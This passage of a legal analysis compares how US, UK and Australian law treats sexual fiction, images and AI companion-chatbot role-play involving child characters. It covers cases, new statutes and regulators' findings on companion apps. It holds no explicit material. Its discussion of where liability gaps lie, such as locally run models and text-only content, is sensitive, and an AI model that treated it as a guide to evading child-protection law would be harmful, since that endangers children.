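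- Karen Fletcher ran a subscription website of stories from her home in Pennsylvania. She pleaded guilty in 2008 and received probation, including a period of home detention.
- Frank McCoy, of Minnesota, put his stories online, where agents in Georgia obtained them. A judge convicted him in 2013 and sentenced him to 18 months, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2015.
- Thomas Arthur ran a paid website in Texas for stories by many authors. A jury convicted him in 2021 on nine counts, five of them for text and the others for drawings and for running the business. He received a 40-year sentence.

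Fletcher, McCoy and Arthur all published their work, and Whorley exchanged emails with other people, so none of these cases involved a story its writer had kept private.

Cases like these are rare. Kinsley's figures for the four general federal obscenity statutes add up to about 84 charges between 2015 and 2023, 54 of them under section 1466, which covers the business of selling obscene matter. She found that federal prosecutors no longer brought obscenity cases over ordinary adult pornography, and that the remaining cases all involved children. In one, prosecutors charged a man with transporting child pornography and an obscene children's book he had written.

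Kinsley concludes that federal obscenity charges now merely duplicate child pornography charges. This seems right for most of her cases but not for Arthur's, in which the convictions were for fiction and drawings. Prosecutors can bring a case over text about invented children, but they seldom do, and when they do, they usually have other grounds for pursuing the defendant.

State courts have also treated private messages as obscene. In *State v. Gunn* (2018), which Kinsley describes, a woman sent a man messages with instructions for abusing particular children. The North Dakota Supreme Court agreed that the messages were obscene and that the First Amendment did not protect them. The case confirms that a private message can meet the *Miller* test, but it has little bearing on fiction because the charge was an attempted sexual offence and the children were real.

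### Private chats on a company's server

If an adult uses a companion app to write a sexual scene with a child character, and a jury would find the text obscene, both the user and the operator could be liable under Section 1462. The section covers sending and receiving obscene matter online across state lines, and messages between the user and the company's server often cross them.

*Stanley* offers the user limited protection here. In *Anderegg*, the government chose to rely only on possession at home. A charge under section 1462 would instead concern transmission, and the Supreme Court has refused to protect the movement of obscene material even when the recipient wants it only for private use. The Fourth Circuit upheld Whorley's convictions on much the same basis, holding that *Stanley* does not stop the government from regulating the channels of commerce.

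A decent argument on the other side is that a private diary in an online document also crosses state lines each time its author saves it, and few people would call that distribution. The role-play is likewise read by, and meant for, only the user. *Stanley* also rests partly on a person's right to receive ideas, so the user could invoke it without showing that an AI model has free speech rights. A court that took the privacy of the home seriously might be reluctant to let the user's protection depend on where the company keeps its computers.

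But a companion app's model writes half of the scene, and the company may charge for the service. The company therefore looks much more like a supplier of obscene matter than like someone helping a customer keep a diary. Arthur's website is the closest precedent, although he sold finished stories that other people could read.

Federal obscenity offences require knowledge, so an operator's best defence would often be that it did not know what its model had written, since a company does not necessarily know what its model writes to each of several million users. That defence is reasonable when the model produces a scene that the operator's filters should have stopped. It is much weaker when the operator offers authors a list of labels for sexualized children, or leaves such characters up after complaints. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from much liability for what users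 post, has an exception for federal criminal law that specifically mentions obscenity.

The law applies differently when the model runs on the user's own computer, because sections 1462 and 1465 depend on transporting the material or intending to, and section 1466 depends on a business. A person who generates obscene text at home, keeps it there and shows it to nobody may commit no federal offence, and *Stanley* would be a strong defence to a state possession charge.

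So a hosted chatbot's replies are probably closer to distribution, at least for the operator, and a local model's replies are closer to private possession at home. This prediction is based on cases about film reels, emails and story websites, and a court could reasonably disagree. The law is clearer for images. If a companion app sends a user an obscene image of a child character, section 1466A applies to the company's distribution and the user's receipt, and *Anderegg* offers a defence only for keeping the image at home.

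### State laws

Nearly every state has its own obscenity law. Oregon is an exception because its constitution protects obscene expression. Several states have also passed laws on virtual images or companion chatbots. Some of these laws address the age of the character, and others address the age of the user.

| State law | What it covers | Whose age matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, virtual child pornography | Images | The character's |
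| Texas, Senate Bill 20 (2025) | Obscene images, including cartoons and AI images | The character's |
| Texas, House Bill 1181 (2023) | Access to sexual websites | The user's |
| California, Senate Bill 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | The user's |
| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Companion chatbots | Neither |

State laws on images now face the same challenge as the federal one. Ramirez (2026), in *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*, reports that prosecutors in Waukesha County charged a man with three counts of possession, and that the defence raised constitutional objections. That was in February, six months before *Anderegg*. Wisconsin's state courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they must follow *Stanley*, which also concerned a state law.

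Texas makes it a crime to possess or promote obscene visual material that appears to depict a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated. Because the law requires obscenity, it avoids the main flaw in the 1996 federal act, but the ban on possession can still be challenged when someone keeps the material at home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes *Anderegg* as a potential constitutional test for Texas law. Texas is in a different federal circuit from *Anderegg*, so judges there could reach the opposite result, and a conflict between circuits would make Supreme Court review more likely.

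California's companion chatbot law, as enacted in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This sexual content rule does not cover an adult who role-plays with a 12-year-old character. It covers a teenager's purely written scene only if the chatbot directly tells the teenager to engage in sexual conduct.

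New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, is narrower still. Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. As enacted, the law had no rules about sexual content or characters' ages.

State legislators have a constitutional reason to focus on users' ages. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sexual websites to check visitors' ages. It reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for children, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do that. A state can therefore keep a 15-year-old out of a sexual companion app without proving that anything on it is obscene for adults. To punish an adult for a written scene with an invented child, the state would have to show that the scene meets all three parts of the *Miller*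 test, and repeat this for each new conversation.

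## United Kingdom law: images, text chats and the 2026 offences

Possessing a sexual image of an invented child is a crime in England and Wales, even in one's own home, so a defendant like Steven Anderegg would have no constitutional defence there. The law on written role-play is less clear. Parliament has not created an offence specifically for sexual fiction about children, but two older laws may apply to it, and one may cover even a user who chats alone.

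The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, 2026, leaves most of that uncertainty in place. Its new offences mainly concern AI image generators, instructions for making abuse images, and pornography in which adults pretend to be children.

### Photographs, pseudo-photographs and drawings

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. It also covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A photorealistic AI picture of a child who never existed fits this definition, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says that AI-generated images will most likely count. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 also makes possession an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years.

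The threshold is low by American standards. McGlynn and colleagues explain that a jury decides whether a picture is indecent by "recognised standards of propriety", and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that it is obscene. Courts have also interpreted "making" an image to include receiving one through social media, so a user who knowingly gets a companion app to send a realistic sexual picture of a child character has probably both made and possessed it.

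Drawings and cartoons come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which prohibits possession of certain images of children. The prosecutor must show that the image is pornographic, that it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and that it shows a child in one of the sexual ways the statute lists. The maximum sentence is three years. Section 62 covers only possession, so prosecutors must use obscenity law against people who distribute the drawings.

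Scotland has no matching offence for drawings. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* likewise includes drawings in its definition of a child sexual abuse image for England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not for Scotland.

The law treats a pseudo-photograph or drawing as showing a child if the predominant impression it conveys is of someone under 18, even if some physical features are an adult's. The 2009 Act expressly covers images of imaginary children.

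This test deals with childlike adult characters more directly than American law does. An adult age on the character card would not be decisive, because the jury would look at the picture. The law is less clear if the card gives a character's age as 15 but the portrait looks like a grown woman, though the portrait probably isn't an image of a child under either Act. An innocent portrait beside a sexual chat is also unlikely to be an offence, since the picture shows nothing indecent.

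None of these offences covers written text. The 2009 Act's definition of an image includes stored data that someone can convert into an image, but that phrase most naturally describes an image file rather than a written scene. McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the image offences do not apply to role-play that is entirely in text.

### Two older laws that may cover text

McGlynn and colleagues, whose analysis covers the law up to March 9, 2026, discuss two offences that were not written with chatbots in mind.

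The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish an obscene article, with a maximum sentence of five years. An article is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. A bad influence on their thoughts is enough, even if no one acts on it, and they need not have been innocent beforehand. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, says in its guidance that material showing criminal sexual activity is likely to be obscene. The Act has a defence for publications that serve the public good, including through literary merit.

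Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a public electronic communications network, or to cause someone else to send one. "Obscene" has its ordinary meaning here, roughly shocking and lewd. The sender must intend the message to be one of these things or know that a reasonable member of the public would see it that way. The maximum sentence is six months in prison.

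Liability under the 1959 Act depends on the material's likely effect on a reader, while liability under section 127 depends on what the sender put on the network. This difference decides most of the cases below.

The researchers also considered the Malicious Communications Act 1988 but found it of little use. The Act requires an intention to distress the recipient, and someone who shares a sexual persona with like-minded users wants them to enjoy it.

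### The author who shares a character card

The case against a card author is the strongest of the three. The author puts the card on a server, and the site transmits it to anyone who opens it. Courts have treated images on a website and comments in a chat room as publications, and a single reader is enough for something to count as published. One court applied the 1959 Act to an online conversation between two people about the sexual abuse of very young children.

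Under the prosecution guidance, a shared scenario involving child sexual abuse is likely to be obscene, but the decision belongs to the jury. McGlynn and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say that such a scenario "will be classed as obscene". Cards also vary a great deal. One with little more than an age and a suggestive opening may contain almost nothing explicit, because the model writes the explicit part later, in private. A prosecutor would have a much better case against a card that sets out the sexual scene itself.

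The author might argue that a conviction violates the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Perrin v UK*, a man convicted over obscene pictures on a website made that argument. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it, partly because anyone could see the material on a free preview page. The acts in the pictures were lawful, so McGlynn and colleagues infer that an author whose scenario depicts unlawful acts would have even less chance. Their inference is persuasive for a public card, although Perrin published pictures, and a fiction writer would have a better claim to literary merit.

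Section 127 probably applies to the author too. Its maximum sentence is much lower, but the prosecutor doesn't need to show that the card would corrupt anyone.

### The user who chats alone

If nobody else can see the conversation, the 1959 Act is hard to apply because it requires a person whom the material is likely to corrupt. The company is a legal person but has no mind to corrupt. The researchers suggest that a court might treat the chatbot as that person, since the company may use the messages to retrain it and so change how the chatbot talks to others. They acknowledge that a court would have to be innovative to accept this argument, and they think that is unlikely.

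That doubt is justified, because courts usually interpret criminal statutes narrowly and a language model is not a person in any ordinary sense. A prosecutor might have a stronger argument by pointing to the company's staff, some of whom may read chats. But the prosecutor would then have to show that staff were likely to read this particular chat and that it would tend to corrupt them. The second point would be hard to prove for a professional moderator.

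McGlynn and colleagues also note that a user who engages with an obscene persona created by the company itself might commit an offence by encouraging the company to publish obscene material. On similar reasoning, courts have convicted people who ordered indecent photographs of children from online advertisers. The user could be guilty even if the company was not.

Section 127 is a much greater risk for the solitary user. It doesn't require anyone to receive or read the message, so it doesn't matter that no human is on the other end. A message typed into a hosted companion app travels over the internet, and McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the offence should apply. A user who writes explicit lines about a child character would find it hard to deny knowing how a reasonable person would regard them. If the user's lines are mild and the model writes the explicit ones, a prosecutor could argue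 that the user caused those messages to be sent, but this is less certain.

The 2026 Act gives this reading some indirect support. It allows ministers to create a defence for authorized testers of AI systems, and it lists offences under both the 1959 Act and section 127 among those that testers might otherwise commit.

Section 127 probably doesn't apply to a person who runs a model on their own computer, because they send nothing over a public network, although typing the same words into an app could be a crime. American law has a similar gap between hosted and local models, but an American user can also invoke *Stanley*.

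A British user could invoke the Convention rights to private life and free expression. *Perrin* would be a weaker precedent against this user than against a card author, because it concerned material that anyone could see. A court might well hesitate to convict someone for a fantasy that nobody else read.

McGlynn and colleagues call prosecution under section 127 "a real possibility" but consider it unlikely in practice. The law seems broad enough to allow it, but private chats rarely come to the attention of the police, who have other priorities. Section 127 may matter most when officers find role-play logs on a device they seized for another reason.

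### The company

A companion app's operator, seemingly the most natural defendant, is hard to prosecute because it is difficult to prove that a company knew or intended anything. English law traditionally attributes a crime of this kind to a company only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" committed it.

An employer can sometimes be liable for an employee's acts, but McGlynn and colleagues reject the comparison between an employee and a chatbot. A chatbot can't form an intention, and nothing in the image offences suggests that Parliament wanted companies to be liable for them in this way. A company could still be guilty if it designed its chatbot to produce indecent images of children, or if its chief executive made a public statement that revealed the necessary knowledge. Otherwise, it would be very difficult to convict the company.

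The text offences raise the same problem in different forms:

- If the company writes and publishes an obscene persona, a senior person must have been responsible for the publication. That is plausible in a small firm but very unlikely in a large one.
- If a user writes the persona, the company might be guilty of assisting the user's offence, but only if someone senior knew enough about it.
- Under section 127, the company might be guilty of causing obscene messages to be sent. Someone senior must have been aware of the message and its obscene nature.

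A prosecutor would therefore prefer evidence about the product's design to evidence about a single chat. Someone decided to include a menu that offers authors labels for sexualized children, like the one the researchers found on Chub AI, and could have reversed that decision. It is easier to trace to a manager than one reply among millions. But a manager who knew about the menu did not necessarily know about a particular obscene message.

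The 2026 Act makes companies somewhat easier to convict. The law firm Wiggin explains in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* that a company can now be liable when a senior manager commits any offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. An earlier law had limited this rule to certain economic crimes. More people's conduct can now make a company liable, which should matter most for large companies. Knowledge is still required, because the manager must have committed the offence.

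McGlynn and colleagues would avoid the problem by creating an offence of dangerous deployment. A person would commit it by supplying a chatbot that had a substantial risk of generating certain content, unless they proved that they had taken all reasonable steps to deal with the risk. The offence would cover text, but the draft refers to simulated sexual activity "with a child under 13", so a scene presented as consensual with a 14-year-old character would fall outside that clause.

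On March 9, 2026, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a different offence for chatbots that produce illegal content or content harmful to children. Wiggin says that the final Act includes an offence of this kind, but this is doubtful. The Act's part on sexual offences contains no such offence, and the government's summary, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, does not mention one.

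### Image generators and abuse manuals

Section 72 of the 2026 Act targets AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse images. It prohibits making or adapting a "thing" for that use, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could cover a small file that modifies a general image model. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived in it is also guilty.

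According to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalize AI developers. The statute has no general exemption for them, but its wording suggests the same result, because an ordinary image generator is not made or adapted for creating abuse images. A companion app could fall within the offence if its operator had tuned the picture feature for that purpose.

Section 72 does not cover a language model tuned to write sexual scenes with children, because the offence depends on the creation of images. It might cover a model adapted to write instructions for an image generator, since it also applies to tools that facilitate the creation of such images.

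Section 75 covers text, but only advice or guidance. Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, which the government calls a "paedophile manual". The original definition left out pseudo-photographs and drawings, so a guide to generating AI abuse images could fall outside it. The 2026 Act extends the offence to guidance about creating those images.

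A sexual story is not a manual merely because it depicts abuse. A role-play might be one if the character gave practical advice on abusing a child, and the fictional setting would be a poor defence if the advice worked in real life. A guide to getting a chatbot to write sexual fiction about children would still fall outside the extended definition, because the chatbot's output would be text rather than an image.

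Section 77 makes it an offence to provide, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years. An operator would not be guilty if users misused its service without its knowledge. A prosecutor using the section against a text-only site would have to connect the role-play to one of the offences listed in the Act's schedule.

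These three offences were not yet in force in August 2026, when the official online text still marked them as prospective. Powell's *MOJ circular*, a notice dated November 9, 2026, lists the sections that the Ministry of Justice had just announced were in force. The list does not include sections 72, 75 or 77.

### Adults who pretend to be children

The new pornography offences have been in force in England and Wales since November 6, 2026. Section 107 covers explicit and realistic images of sexual activity between at least two people, one of whom is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Possession carries up to three years in prison and publication up to five. The Director of Public Prosecutions must approve each prosecution.

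This offence applies to age play between real adults, which the older image laws would not cover if the performers plainly looked like adults. It does not apply if the suggestion that the person is really under 16 is "fanciful", so an obviously middle-aged performer in a school uniform may be outside the law. A performer who possesses the images also has a defence if nobody involved was under 16 and the act involved no non-consensual harm.

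The table compares section 107 with the older offences.

| Offence | Images covered | Who counts as a child | Maximum for possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs | Photographs and images that look like them | Someone under 18, or who gives that impression in a pseudo-photograph | 5 years |
| Prohibited images | Other images, including drawings | Someone, real or imaginary, who gives the impression of being under 18 | 3 years |
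| Adults portraying children | Explicit, realistic images of people who appear real | Someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | 3 years |

Section 107 does not cover written role-play. Words can still matter as evidence, because the jury considers how a reasonable person would understand the image together with any accompanying sound or information. A caption saying that a performer is 15 could therefore determine the verdict.

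The same rule may help people who possess AI-generated pictures. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the new offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says they apply only to pornography showing people who appear real to a reasonable person. A cartoon companion such as Ani would not qualify. A photorealistic picture of an adult character pretending to be a child might, but under section 107 the reasonable person also considers the accompanying information. If the app clearly labels the picture as AI-generated, that person would know that nobody in it is real. The label would not help if the character looked like a child, because the picture would then be a pseudo-photograph.

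Section 106 deals with pornography about sex between relatives. It covers close blood and adoptive relatives at any age, and step- and foster relatives if one person is, or is pretending to be, under 18. Whether the people look real is judged from the image alone, so an AI label would probably make less difference here. The offence again doesn't cover text, although role-play often involves family stories.

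Some adult performers object that the new laws could criminalize consensual material. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their review procedures. Platforms can be expected to do this when the limits of an offence are unclear, because they lose less by removing a lawful video than by keeping an unlawful one.

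### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Criminal law deals with conduct after the fact, whereas the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, requires services to reduce risks in advance. The Act was written for search engines and for services where users encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that talks only to its own user can fall outside it.

Ofcom, quoted by McGlynn and colleagues, says the Act covers sites where users can create chatbots and make them available to others, as they can on character platforms. Any text, images or videos those chatbots produce count as user-generated content. A private scene with a character from a shared library is therefore regulated, while an identical scene with a companion the company designed may not be. The Act probably also covers chatbots built into social networks.

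The Act doesn't require the services it covers to remove all sexual role-play about children. Its strongest duties concern "priority" offences, which include the older image offences. The 2026 Act adds the new pornography offences to that list, so platforms will also have to deal with images of adults portraying children under 16.

Some offences under the 1959 Act are priority offences, although McGlynn and colleagues say that offences under that Act and section 127 are not. Schedule 6 of the Online Safety Act includes obscene articles that tend to deprave and corrupt people by encouraging them to commit certain child sex offences. A character card might meet that description if it promoted real abuse, but might not if it only depicted abuse. For most written role-play, the duty to act is uncertain at best.

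A separate part of the Act requires services that publish or generate pornography to use highly effective age checks. It excludes pornography that consists only of text, even if the text appears with emojis or a non-pornographic image. This duty would therefore not cover a chatbot that offers sexual role-play in text and has a drawing of a young girl as its avatar. The exclusion no longer applies once the chatbot generates pornographic pictures. Closing this gap would keep children away from the service, but it would not limit which characters adults can use.

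The 2026 Act lets the government extend the regime without another Act of Parliament. According to Wiggin, ministers can make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. This could bring one-to-one companions under Ofcom's supervision. But the power covers only illegal content and priority offences, so regulations would probably address generated images more than text whose legal status is unsettled.

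Ofcom's recent work also focuses on images. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after Grok produced sexualized pictures of real people, including children. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November Ofcom proposed tougher rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), in which the government announced the plans, says that platforms will have to remove offenders as soon as they share such material. That rule would do little about a scene that a user writes with a chatbot and never shares.

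## Australia, Canada and other countries: when written fiction is an offence

In Australia, writing a sexual scene about an invented child is a serious crime if reasonable people would find the scene offensive, even if the writer never shows it to anyone. Canada also criminalizes some written fiction, but its Supreme Court protects work that a person writes alone and keeps private. Japan's child pornography law covers only real children, so sexual material about invented children falls under its general obscenity law.

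The Australian rule is the broadest of these. In February 2026 a Sydney court applied it to a novel whose main character is 18.

### How Australian law defines the material

Australia has both Commonwealth (federal) and state offences. The Commonwealth offences mostly concern material that people send or obtain over a phone or internet connection. The states also punish making or keeping such material offline.

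Section 473.1 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code has separate rules for pictures and words (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The rule for pictures applies to anyone who is under 18 or looks it, and it expressly includes a "representation" of a person as well as a real one. The rule for words covers a person who is or "is implied to be" under 18. Under both rules, the person must be in a sexual pose, engaged in sexual activity, or in the presence of someone who is. Apparent or implied sexual activity is also enough.

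In New South Wales, section 91FB of the *Crimes Act 1900* (AustLII) covers both pictures and written descriptions of anyone who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child". The state has long set the age limit for these offences at 16 rather than 18.

The word "implied" extends the offence to characters with no stated age, and most characters on companion apps have none. A mention of a school year or a birthday could be enough to imply one.

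Only the rules for pictures mention a "representation" of a person, so a defendant might argue that the rules for words cover only real people. A 2008 decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, *McEwen v Simmons*, makes that argument difficult. Alan McEwen had sexual cartoons based on the child characters in *The Simpsons*, and a magistrate convicted him of a Commonwealth offence and a state offence. He appealed on the ground that a cartoon character is not a "person". Justice Adams dismissed the appeal, holding that the word includes imaginary people and that a figure can be a person even if it differs from a realistic human being in some respects. He accepted that the law's main purpose was to prevent the abuse of real children, but thought it was also meant to deter material that could feed demand for abuse images.

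*McEwen* concerned drawings, but the court's reading of "person" applies just as naturally to prose. It is less clear whether barely human characters count, such as an elf or a talking animal with a child's manner. That probably depends on how human the character seems.

### The offensiveness test and the defences

Both laws cover material only if it presents the child in a way that reasonable people would regard as offensive "in all the circumstances". The court has to consider generally accepted standards of morality and decency, any literary, artistic or educational merit in the material, and its general character, such as whether it is medical or scientific. New South Wales adds journalistic merit.

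Under American law, serious literary value prevents a conviction for obscenity, but an Australian court can accept that a novel has some merit and still find it offensive. The Conversation's *A Sydney ‘dark romance’ author is charged with producing child sex abuse* (2025) correctly states that a defence of literary merit is unavailable. New South Wales abolished its defence for genuine artistic purposes in 2010, but courts still consider merit when deciding whether the material is offensive.

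The Commonwealth defences are narrow. They cover conduct that helps enforce the law or administer justice, research that a minister has approved in writing, and police officers acting reasonably in the course of their duties. They also cover people who in good faith help the eSafety Commissioner or develop content filters under an industry code or standard. None of the defences covers private use or fiction.

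New South Wales also has a defence for material that the national classification scheme has classified and not banned. A publisher could use this defence for a finished book, but people don't submit chatbot conversations for classification.

### How the offences apply to a chat

Section 474.22 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code makes it a crime to use a phone or internet service to access, solicit, send or publish child abuse material, or to cause it to be transmitted to oneself. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A user who asks a companion app for a sexual scene with a child character has probably solicited the material and, if the app complies, caused its transmission. The prosecutor must prove that the user intended the act and was at least reckless about whether the result would be child abuse material.

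Keeping the chat can be a separate offence, also with a 15-year maximum. This offence came from a 2019 bill that also replaced the term "child pornography material" in Commonwealth law, according to an explanatory memorandum on the Federal Register of Legislation. Under the Code, a person possesses data if they control it on someone else's computer, "whether inside or outside Australia". A saved conversation on an American company's server could therefore count as the user's possession.

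A person who runs a model at home may avoid the Commonwealth offences if they never send or obtain the text online. State law covers most of these cases, because New South Wales punishes producing or possessing the material even if it is never transmitted. In the United States and Britain, someone who writes the same text on their own computer and keeps it there may commit no offence.

The most serious Commonwealth offence for an operator is creating, running or promoting an electronic service intending that people use it for child abuse material. The maximum sentence is 20 years. An operator whose filters merely fail would lack that intention. But the Code's rules for attributing fault to companies are unusually broad. A prosecutor can rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, without identifying a guilty director. A menu of labels for sexualized children would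 help prove such a culture.

The Code exempts internet providers and Australian hosting services that act solely in that capacity. A companion app could hardly rely on this exemption, because it does much more than carry its users' messages.

Under the definition, material "describes" a child if it contains "data from which text or sounds can be generated". Read literally, this phrase might cover the weights of almost any language model, since the model can generate such a description. A court would almost certainly limit it to data that encodes a particular text, such as a compressed file. The definition applies more easily to a character card, which is already text and can itself describe a child.

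### A novel about an adult who pretends to be a toddler

Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive at a Christian charity in Sydney, wrote an erotic novel under a pen name and sent it to 21 advance readers in March 2025. The main character is an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. After a complaint, police searched Mastrosa's home, found 16 printed copies, and charged her with producing, disseminating and possessing child abuse material.

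Lauren Ashley Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that the character was an adult acting out a fantasy and that the book depicted no real child, according to Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*. Cunneen said the law does not stop people from writing about fictional adults who play such roles. She also said that this kind of role-play is legal between consenting adults, according to The Nightly's *Lauren Ashley Mastrosa*.

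The police officer who had read the novel for the case thought it portrayed the character at different ages, but conceded that any sexual touching or intercourse took place only where she was 18. The prosecutor relied on particular chapters, arguing that anyone who read them in isolation from the rest of the novel would be reading about someone implied to be a child, and that statements of her age elsewhere did not change that.

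Magistrate Bree Chisholm read the whole book and found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges on February 10, 2026. 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* reports that she found the character was implied to be a child, despite repeated references to her being 18, because of her childlike language and behaviour. Chisholm considered it important that these appeared in the same passages as the sexual activity, which left the reader picturing a young child. The Independent's *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse* reports that she expressly rejected the defence's submission on implied age.

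On April 28, Chisholm imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which an offender serves outside prison, and placed Mastrosa on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum for each offence was ten years in prison. Bolza reports in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book* that the defence called the book a mistake and said the copies had been destroyed, while the prosecution said the book normalized abuse and fuelled the market for such material. Chisholm accepted that Mastrosa had cooperated with police, but thought a conviction was necessary because of how much she had written and the need to deter others.

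Mastrosa appealed against the conviction and the sentence. Bolza wrote in *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* that the case would come before Parramatta District Court in June 2026. No report of an outcome had appeared by early December. In such appeals, a District Court judge normally reviews the evidence afresh, so the judge could reach a different view of the character's implied age.

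The ruling could mean only that a stated age of 18 doesn't protect an author whose sexual scenes otherwise describe a small child, or it could mean more broadly that an adult who pretends to be a child is implied to be one.

The narrow reading fits the statute better. The law covers a person who is implied to be a child, and a character who is openly pretending is implied to be an adult. The broad reading would also have the strange result that two adults could lawfully engage in age play but risk prison for describing it to each other in a text message. But the magistrate faced a real problem, because if a stated age always settled the matter, an author could make any scene lawful by giving the character an adult age.

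### What the case implies for age play with a chatbot

Applying the ruling to chatbots requires inference, because Mastrosa wrote a finished novel for human readers. The ruling also came from a local court, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

A character's stated adult age would probably protect an Australian companion-app user less than it protected Mastrosa, whose book repeated the age many times. On an app, the age may appear once, on a card the user never sees during the chat, while the character's childlike speech continues for hundreds of messages. A court that followed Chisholm would look mainly at the sexual part of the conversation. A scene in which both characters plainly remain adults, and talk like adults outside the game, would be much easier to defend.

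The same rule also applies when the user plays the child and the AI plays an adult, because the definition covers any person the material describes.

Privacy would help the user less than in the United States, because a person can commit the offences of accessing or possessing the material without showing it to anyone. A defendant could argue that a fantasy nobody else reads is less offensive "in all the circumstances", and the statutory list of factors is open-ended enough to allow this. But the listed factors concern community standards and the material itself, so a court might give the lack of readers little weight.

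The user's best argument may be that they did not intend to access such material, since models sometimes introduce childlike behaviour that nobody requested. This is true of a user who stops at that point, but one who continues for an hour would have difficulty claiming it.

Police learned of Mastrosa's novel because someone complained. A private chat has no advance readers, so a case would more likely start with a seized phone or a report from the chatbot company. Australia's regulator has asked companies whether they make such reports.

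### What eSafety learned from four companies

In October 2025, the eSafety Commissioner issued notices requiring Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they protected Australians. eSafety's definition of child sexual exploitation and abuse material includes text and AI-generated content, so its questions covered written role-play as well as pictures. Every company except Character.AI left some models without filters.

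The table shows how the companies responded to what they detected and how many people worked on safety, according to eSafety. It covers July to September 2025 and again relies on the companies' own answers.

| Service | Response to prompts for abuse material | Reports to outside bodies | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Pop-up when it filtered a reply; ban or suspension only if the model's output contained new abuse material | Known material in prompts, but not new material | 37 |
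| Chai | A separate model refused and condemned the request; no warning that it could be criminal | None stated | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | For images: removal, a warning about criminality, and deletion of the account | Images, to an enforcement authority | None |
| Nomi | For image requests, told the user to stop; seven-day suspension for repeated attempts | None stated | None dedicated |

Character.AI had the most complete system. Its 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. But it treated users inconsistently, because a user who asked for new abuse material could be banned if the filter failed but not if it worked.

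Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about child abuse material during the quarter, compared with 47 at Chub AI, eight at Chai and two at Nomi. These figures are a very poor measure of how much material each service contained, because Character.AI was much larger and a company with no dedicated safety staff is likely to confirm few reports.

Chai said it classified the purpose of a conversation instead of relying on keywords, and that its engineers spent up to 40 percent of their time on safety. Classifying purpose makes sense for fiction because innocent and abusive scenes can share much of their vocabulary. But Chai did not apply this classification to every model.

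Chub AI had the toughest stated response of the four, but it applied to images the service detected in prompts, and the service's only filter for new abuse material in prompts was a list of words. Before the company withdrew from Australia, its site also showed Australian users a message suggesting a way around its own local restrictions.

Nomi had seven employees. It blocked some keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating characters who presented as minors. It also did not let users share characters, so it had no public library like Chub AI's. But its terms of service did not specifically prohibit generating child abuse material. eSafety considered the seven-day suspension inappropriate for unlawful material.

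After the notices, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians, and Chai stopped offering free access in Australia. eSafety welcomed the changes, though most concern the user's age. Two address content: Nomi gave every persona a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material, and Chai began redirecting prompts linked to certain harms.

### The industry codes and penalties

The notices only required the companies to provide information. Binding duties to act come from two sets of rules under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, which differ in how they treat the user's age.

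The Age-Restricted Material Codes, the last of which took effect on March 9, 2026, protect children from material that adults may lawfully see. A companion chatbot must either avoid generating sexually explicit material or use appropriate age checks. These codes allow a service that checks ages properly to offer adults sexual role-play.

The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards apply to child abuse material regardless of the user's age. They require companies to design their services to prevent it, and companion services to report both known and newly created material. An operator therefore can't solve the problem of childlike characters by admitting only adults.

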